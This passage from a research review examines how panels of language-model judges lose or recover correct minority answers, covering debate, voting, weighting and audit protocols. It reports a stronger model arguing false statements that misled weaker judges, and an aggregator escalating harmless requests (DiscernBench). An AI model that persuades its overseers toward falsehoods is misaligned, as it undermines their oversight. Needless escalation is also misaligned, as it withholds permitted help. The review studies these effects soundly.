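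Weighting the votes of weak judges may work better than counting them equally. When a model makes many attempts at a problem, one is often right, but the system fails to pick it out. Weaver, a method for combining weak judges of very uneven quality, narrowed the gap between generating a right answer and selecting it by 14.5% on average and did better than majority voting, according to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025).

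Discussion made the panels in *SLMJury* worse. The judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised each other's and revised their own for up to five rounds, stopping if they all agreed. When three copies of Qwen3-4B started out split, a judge with the right verdict gave it up in 35% to 40% of cases. The copies were equally able, so this rate doesn't describe a weaker judge facing stronger ones. The mixed Qwen panel mentioned earlier scored 84.52%, below both its best member alone (87.81%) and its second-best, Qwen3-1.7B (85.96%).

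### Judging a debate between stronger models

Carro and colleagues tested whether a judge does better after hearing a stronger model argue both sides. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges, who were people or models weaker than Opus on general benchmarks, chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

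| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, chose correctly nearly three-quarters of the time by itself but did no better than chance after reading the debate. The stronger model's argument for the false statement evidently led Gemma to get many more answers wrong.

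The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* correctly describes the gains, but every other model judge in the table was still far more accurate than the people. Carro and colleagues think the models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from the debates. The people's accuracy began below chance, partly because the study balanced people with a correct general belief about the topic against people with a false one.

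In another version, Opus argued for just one statement, true or false, and the judge could question Opus. Hearing only one side is closer to the situation of a cheap model reading an expensive model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%, a statistically significant drop.

Carro and colleagues also had model judges confer after the debate. To create disagreement, they instructed some judges to start from a true general belief and others from a false one. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (25.8% of the time versus 17.7%), the same imbalance mentioned earlier. Forcing the three to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

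Groups of seven judges drawn from five different models did better. Outnumbered judges switched their answer 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% of the time when they were wrong, and accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in these groups different demographic profiles, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

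## Which protocols stop a correct minority answer from being lost?

A panel can lose a correct minority answer in three ways. The member that has it may never state it, may drop it during discussion, or may keep it and be outvoted. Most protocols address only one of these.

### Before discussion: sealed answers

The simplest protection is to save a permanent copy of the round 0 answers, so that discussion can't erase them. The panel can also vote on them without any discussion.

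*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared that vote with nine kinds of discussion, which differed in length and in who read whose answers. Each panel had five copies of one model and took seven tests, from arithmetic to common sense. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | One copy | Vote without discussion | Best of nine discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
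| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting takes five responses per question, and two rounds of discussion take fifteen. Qwen's result depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where its copies scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of discussion. Without that test, voting and discussion tie for Qwen at about 73%, while voting stays more than 2 points ahead for Llama.

#### Why discussion may leave the average unchanged

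Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each copy gives every possible answer a weight and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. When it reads the panel's answers, it adds one to each answer's weight for every member that gave that answer.

Suppose each of five copies gives the right answer a weight of 6 and a wrong answer a weight of 4, so it is right 60% of the time. Each answer given in a round then adds 1 to that answer's weight. On average, three of the five answers are right, and the weights become 9 and 6, which is still 60%. If all five are right, the weights become 11 and 4 (73%), and if only one is right, they become 7 and 8 (47%). These gains and losses balance out on average, so the expected chance of a right answer never changes, a property that makes the process a martingale. In the experiments, the copies' average accuracy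 stayed nearly flat from round to round.

Discussion can make the majority vote less accurate even when average individual accuracy stays the same. Five independent copies of a model that are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority 68% of the time. If discussion makes them unanimous without changing their average accuracy, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

The theorem assumes that members are equally able, read everyone's answers and respond only to how many members give each answer. It leaves out arguments, which a lone right member needs to persuade the others. It therefore describes discussions in which right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, which wasn't true of most of the pairs that Nilayam and colleagues tested.

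#### Locking in right answers

Choi and colleagues used the answer key to find out how much a panel could gain by never losing a right answer. Once a Qwen copy gave the right answer, the software kept that answer for all later rounds. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary discussion and 77% for the vote.

The 83% figure is a generous upper limit, because a copy that changes its answer at random gets several chances to pick the right one, which the software then keeps. On a two-option test where the copies were right about half the time, locking raised accuracy to as much as 66%.

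A real system has no answer key, so Choi and colleagues tried using the majority's answer instead. In one version, copies that agreed with the majority kept their answers. In the other, each copy adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both versions scored roughly 2 to 5 points higher than ordinary discussion, but neither beat the plain vote on average. Because both favour the majority even when it is wrong, they would make a lone right answer disappear faster.

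Sealing has the same weakness at the count, where a lone right answer still loses.

### During discussion: getting members to speak up

Voting on sealed answers can't help when no member has enough information to answer alone. Discussion is then the only way to combine what the members know, and it works only if members who disagree say so. Mansuri and colleagues built a model of when a right minority can win in such a discussion. It has four behaviours:

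- *Withholding*: a member that privately disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway, with probability *c*.
- *Internalising*: a member that has withheld its answer also adopts the majority's answer privately, with probability *a*.
- *Reconsidering*: a member that states its own answer thinks again, with a probability of *ρ* times the share of visible answers that disagree with it.
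- *Correcting*: a member that thinks again ends up with the right answer, with probability *r*.

#### The critical rate of withholding

Suppose only a few members of a large team have the right answer. Every such member affects the number of right members in two ways in each round.

1. With probability *c*, it withholds its answer, and it then adopts the wrong one with probability *a*. The average loss is *ca* right members.
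2. With probability 1 − *c*, it states its answer. Every answer it reads disagrees, so it thinks again with probability *ρ* and becomes wrong with probability 1 − *r*. Meanwhile, each of its *q* readers sees one dissenting answer among *q* and thinks again with probability *ρ*/*q*. Together, the readers add *ρr* right members on average.

The net gain from speaking is *ρr* − *ρ*(1 − *r*) = *ρ*(2*r* − 1), which Mansuri and colleagues call the net correction rate, *γ*. The right answer spreads only if

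(1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*, or *c* < *c*\* = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

If *γ* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.3, the critical withholding rate *c*\* is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. When members withhold 20% of the time, each right member adds 0.08 right members per round and loses 0.06, so the minority grows by about 2% a round. At 30%, each adds 0.07 and loses 0.09, so the minority shrinks by about 2% a round.

If members never internalise what they say, *c*\* is 1, and withholding alone doesn't cause the right answer to be lost. If thinking again leads to the right answer at most half the time, *γ* is zero or negative, and a small correct minority can't grow even when everyone speaks up.

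In this example, even without withholding, a minority of 10 in 100 would grow to only about 13 after three rounds. The formula therefore shows whether the minority will grow or shrink, but not whether it will win in the short discussions most systems use. It also uses the same rates of withholding and correction for all members, though these rates probably differ between weaker and stronger models.

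#### Testing the formula

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on tasks in which panels of five copies had to choose the stronger of two job candidates by counting favourable findings. The briefing that everyone read had three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most members had private notes with two findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they counted 4 to 3 for the weaker candidate and chose wrongly. Up to three members had notes that made their own count 5 to 4 for the stronger candidate. The private notes of all five members together always favoured the stronger candidate.

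In each of three rounds, every member published a recommendation and could disclose one finding. Each member also gave its answer in private, in response to a separate prompt. The nine models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each panel worked under one of three conditions. In one, members were instructed to be honest and told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". In another, the instructions emphasized cohesion, and the third had no added instruction.

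Members withheld more often when the instruction valued cohesion and less often when it asked for honesty. The further a panel's withholding rate was above its own critical rate, the less it gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on two other tests, including one on medical diagnosis. On a version of MuSiQue with the evidence split between members, the relationship was unclear, and discussion helped even though the formula predicted no recovery. Mansuri and colleagues found that panels often recovered when members disclosed decisive evidence, which the formula doesn't include.

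To test causation, they also had the software control what four of the models said in public. When it replaced every public answer with the majority's, nearly all the gain from discussion disappeared. When it published every member's private answer, only GPT-4o-mini's panels improved. The other three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. An instruction to speak up can therefore help only models that hold back, which may be uncommon among newer models. But it does address a specific loss, unlike the reward prompt that Wynn and colleagues tried.

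#### Turning reasoning off

Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others, but their panels were still above the critical rate under all three instructions. They often adopted the majority's answer in private too, which raises *a* and lowers *c*\*. Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five models and set it to its lowest level in a sixth. All six then gained more from discussion, though withholding didn't change consistently.

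They also found that reasoning models mostly disclosed evidence for their own choice. GPT-4o-mini was the weaker model and used the decisive evidence less well, but it disclosed more of that evidence and gained more from discussion.

These results don't justify switching reasoning off in general. The experiment fixed the members' initial accuracy by deciding who received which notes, but on ordinary maths or science questions, models without reasoning would start with fewer right answers. Reasoning also made models less likely to adopt their peers' wrong answers in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. In this experiment, members exchanged only recommendations and single findings, not arguments, and every panel consisted of copies of one model.

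#### Appointing a dissenter

A panel can also assign a member to disagree. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews evidence that a devil's advocate can improve decisions in human teams. However, people argue less persuasively for views they don't hold, and colleagues may dislike them for constantly objecting. The paper also describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate to human teams predicting risks, which improved the teams' decisions under the right conditions.

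A model that must always object will object to right answers as readily as to wrong ones, so only the content of its objections can help the group tell which answer is right. Appointed dissenters hardly swayed their partners in Qian's discussions, and one eventually made the stronger copies less accurate in a panel that Nilayam and colleagues ran. An appointed dissenter is therefore a poor substitute for a model that disagrees because it worked out a different answer.

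### At the count: weighted votes

A plain vote treats all members as equally reliable. If the panel knows each member's track record, it can give better members more weight. For questions with two possible answers and members that err independently, the best weight for a member with accuracy *p* is its log-odds,

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that a vote from a member with 80% accuracy multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by four, because the member is four times as likely to choose an answer when that answer is right as when it is wrong. For independent votes, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add.

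A model with 80% accuracy therefore has a weight of 1.39, and one with 65% accuracy has a weight of 0.62. The 80% model outweighs two 65% models (1.24 combined) but not three (1.86).

In a panel of one 80% model and two 65% models, a plain vote is right 78.7% of the time if their errors are independent. The weighted vote always follows the stronger model, even when both weaker models are right, so it is right 80% of the time. If a third 65% model joins the panel, the weighted vote overrules the stronger model only when all three weaker models agree against it, and accuracy rises to 82.1%.

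A single weaker model always loses a weighted vote against a stronger one, even when the weaker model is right. Weighting therefore mainly protects a stronger model from being outvoted, as GPT-5 was when Pappu and colleagues took a vote on Humanity's Last Exam.

#### More than two options

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the formula to questions with *K* options:

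*w* = ln((*K* − 1)*p* / (1 − *p*)).

They prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate on average than this weighted vote if the models err independently and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, the 80% model's weight is 2.48 and the 65% model's is 1.72. Two 65% models now outweigh the 80% model when they agree, because two independent models would seldom pick the same wrong option out of three.

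Kim and colleagues found that real models often make the same mistakes, so the formula gives too much weight to agreement among similar models, especially copies of one model.

#### Weights without an answer key

The formula needs each member's accuracy, which is normally measured on questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues instead estimated it from how often the models agreed with one another. They tested this on panels of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, which answered without discussion.

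| Test | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which of two responses is better) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (who will leave a maternal health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote beat the plain vote on all three tests but lost to the best single model on MMLU. It almost always beat the plain vote across 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models, sometimes by several points. It takes only a few seconds of ordinary computing once the models have answered.

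Ai and colleagues also selected the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models gave the same wrong answer. The plain vote was right on 17.2% of these, and the weighted vote was still right on only 24.8%. Estimating accuracy from agreement could make shared errors more damaging, because two models that share mistakes would look more reliable than they are.

How much weighting votes can help depends on how much the judges differ in ability. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that for independent judges only slightly better than chance, the advantage of weighted votes over equal votes grows with the variance of the judges' accuracies. Judges who are equally accurate should have equal votes.

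One rule for human groups was designed to let well-informed minorities prevail. Members predict what others will answer, and the group chooses the answer that is more popular than predicted. Ai and colleagues replaced these predictions with estimates from the models' past answers. In a simulation with four models and two options, this rule was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a plain vote. Ai and colleagues think the rule suits human groups because it exploits shared biases that matter less in language models.

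### After the count: overturning the vote

A panel can also accept the majority answer by default but look for reasons to overturn it. *Minority Sentinel* tests this approach and provides some of the most direct evidence on rescuing minority answers.

In each panel, GPT-4o-mini was told to act as a rigorous auditor, Gemini 2.0 Flash as a balanced analyst and Claude Haiku 4.5 as an intuitive challenger. The models answered 1,754 questions separately and then discussed them for two rounds. At the end, the panels were split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone member was right on 175 of them (25.5%). Choosing the lone member's answer on only those 175 questions would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

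The method extracts 22 features from each debate log:

- ten about how the members argued, such as whether the lone member kept its position and introduced new information, and how often others endorsed each side's reasoning
- four about the vote, such as how many different answers there were at the start
- eight from GPT-4o, which judges both sides' reasoning without knowing the right answer, for example by scoring it from 1 to 5 and noting whether the lone member found an error

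A small classifier, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, uses these features to estimate the probability that the lone member is right. The system overturns the vote if that probability is above a threshold. *Minority Sentinel* trained the classifier on four fifths of the split votes at a time and tested it on the rest.

| What decides the 686 splits | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy (points) |
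|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the lone member | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| A simpler classifier with the same features | 24 | 12 | +0.68 |
| *Minority Sentinel* | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |
| A perfect judge | 175 | 0 | +9.98 |

GPT-4o recovered more correct answers than the classifier, but it overturned so many other votes that accuracy fell. The classifier gained 1.71 of a possible 10 points by reversing only 48 votes.

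The most useful features measured how much endorsement each side's reasoning received. Without GPT-4o's judgments, the classifier still gained 1.43 points, so a panel could skip those calls and lose little of the gain.

The gains came mostly on tests whose answers members can check. On grade-school maths, the method recovered 11 of 16 correct minority answers and made no wrong reversals. On common-sense questions, where the lone member was right most often, it recovered 3 of 54.

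#### How far to trust the result

The lone member isn't always the weaker model. The analysis doesn't include the three models' solo scores, so we can't tell how many of the 175 right answers came from a weaker model. The role instructions also affected who dissented. GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to resist groupthink, was the lone member in 6 of the 9 wrong reversals.

Tuning also makes the gain look larger. *Minority Sentinel* chose a separate threshold for each test to maximise the gain on the same predictions it then reported. The best single threshold for all six tests, also chosen from those predictions, gained only 1.08 points. A high enough threshold reverses nothing and gives zero gain, so choosing the best threshold for each test nearly guarantees the result the paper stresses, that the method never lowered accuracy on any test. Any common threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 gave some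 gain, which is better evidence that the features are useful.

The comparison methods may look worse than they are. The 511 wrong reversals for always following the lone member are all the splits in which that member was wrong. The majority may also have been wrong in some of them, and reversing the vote there would not have lowered accuracy. No member was right at the end on about 275 questions, some of which were probably splits. If the paper counted GPT-4o's reversals in the same way, and the majority was also wrong in at least 25 of its 94 wrong reversals, GPT-4o would have improved accuracy. The classifier's 9 wrong reversals seem to be real losses, because the paper's review of them describes majorities that were right.

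The method also works only on answers that survive until the last round. If the lone member was right at the start but switched to the majority's answer during discussion, no split remains to examine. Adding sealed answers to the log would fix this, but it would also add many disagreements that discussion had rightly settled.

#### Checking where the reasoning splits

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, have a model check only the point of disagreement. Their software, AgentAuditor, breaks every member's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing to form a tree. Where the tree branches, a judge model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. Yang and colleagues trained this judge on cases with known answers so that it wouldn't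 simply favour the branch with more members.

The table shows how often each method gave the right answer when the majority was right and when it was wrong. In the cases where the majority was wrong, at least one other member was right. AMC is a set of competition maths problems.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
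| Vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A judge that reads the members' full answers | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

AgentAuditor recovered about two thirds of the correct minority answers on grade-school maths but lost 2.7% of the correct majority answers. The vote was right on about 84% of these questions, so the loss affected about 2 questions in every 100. Overall accuracy still rose by 3 to 5 points. AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question to reach its decision, compared with 1,762 for the judge that read everything.

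Identifying the faulty step seems to help keep a correct minority answer from being lost, as it helps with corrections during discussion. In one example, AgentAuditor rejected a branch that mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes.

The models were small, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains were smaller for the more accurate ones. After a debate on grade-school maths, AgentAuditor added 3.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 93.6% by voting. In each of the results by model, all the agents ran the same model, so these results don't show how AgentAuditor treats a weaker model among stronger ones.

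### Passing the disagreement on

A panel that can't settle a disagreement can attach a minority report that gives the dissenting answer and the reasons for it. A later program or a person then decides. The report helps only if whoever receives it examines the reasons.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which a correct minority answer was lost. Three copies of one model acted as medical specialists on a question about a brain scan. The radiology specialist correctly identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but the cardiology and internal medicine specialists called them normal. The model that combined their reports noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant. Without going back to the scan, it chose the wrong answer because two of the three specialists supported it.

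In another case from the same paper, all three specialists gave the same wrong answer, so there was no minority view to report.

A protocol can also give a lone objection too much weight. *DiscernBench* (2026) tests whether models know when to cooperate with a request and when to escalate it. When a fourth model combined the recommendations of three specialist models, it generally escalated harmless cases more often than a majority vote did. In one example, a single specialist's concern outweighed two sound recommendations to cooperate.

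#### Which disagreements deserve a person's time?

The splits in *Minority Sentinel* can be used to estimate roughly what would happen if a person reviewed every disagreement. The reviewer would read 686 cases, about 39 for every 100 questions, to find 175 right minority answers. If the majority is right in all the other cases, a reviewer who picks the right side 90% of the time would save about 158 right minority answers and overturn about 51 right majority answers, raising accuracy by about 6 percentage points. A reviewer who is right less than about 74% of the time would do worse than the majority vote alone.

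Sending fewer cases to human reviewers would save time. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) sorts disagreements among content-moderation models by whether the models' conclusions agree and whether their reasons are similar. This sorting was better at identifying posts that divided human annotators than measures of how much the models disagreed. It hasn't yet been tested with human reviewers, and a post that divides annotators may not have a right answer for a minority to hold.

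*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues, without an experiment, that some disagreements should go to a person, while others show that the models don't yet share an understanding of the case and should first trigger a search for more information. This distinction could help a correct dissenter, because the majority may need that information to see that the dissenter is right.

A minority report should probably go to a fresh reviewer rather than back to the stronger model, because *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* found losses when models learned that an expert disagreed.

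### Comparing savings, damage and cost

The gains in this table come from different models and tests, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Protocol | What it saves | What it breaks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed answers, then a plain vote (Choi and colleagues) | every initial answer, on record; 2.5 to 3.1 points over the best discussion | any lone right answer still loses the vote | 5 responses per question instead of 15 |
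| Instruction to voice dissent (Mansuri and colleagues) | right answers that members would have withheld | not measured separately | one line in the prompt, plus the discussion |
| Log-odds weights (Ai and colleagues) | 0.5 to 1.5 points over a plain vote in the panel of four stronger models | a lone weaker model always loses to a stronger one | accuracy estimates, but no extra responses |
| GPT-4o as arbiter (*Minority Sentinel*) | 70 of 175 right minority answers | up to 94 right majorities | one reading of each split debate |
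| Trained classifier (*Minority Sentinel*) | 39 of 175 | 9 right majorities | a discussion, labelled examples and a GPT-4o audit of each split |
| Checking where reasoning splits (Yang and colleagues) | 65% of right minority answers on GSM8K, 82% on AMC | 2.7% and 8.3% of right majorities | a trained judge and 973 tokens per question |
| Minority report to a person | up to all 175 in the same splits | depends on the reviewer | about 39 reviews per 100 questions |

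A panel whose members start with the same information on every question can begin with sealed answers and a vote, which take the least computation. Discussion is mainly useful when members have different evidence. In either case, the panel can reserve more demanding checks for questions on which the sealed answers differ. How much checking is appropriate then depends on how serious a wrong reversal would be. The trained classifier overturned few votes, so it suits a panel whose majority is usually right. When missing a correct dissent would have serious consequences, a person who can check the disputed step is a better choice.
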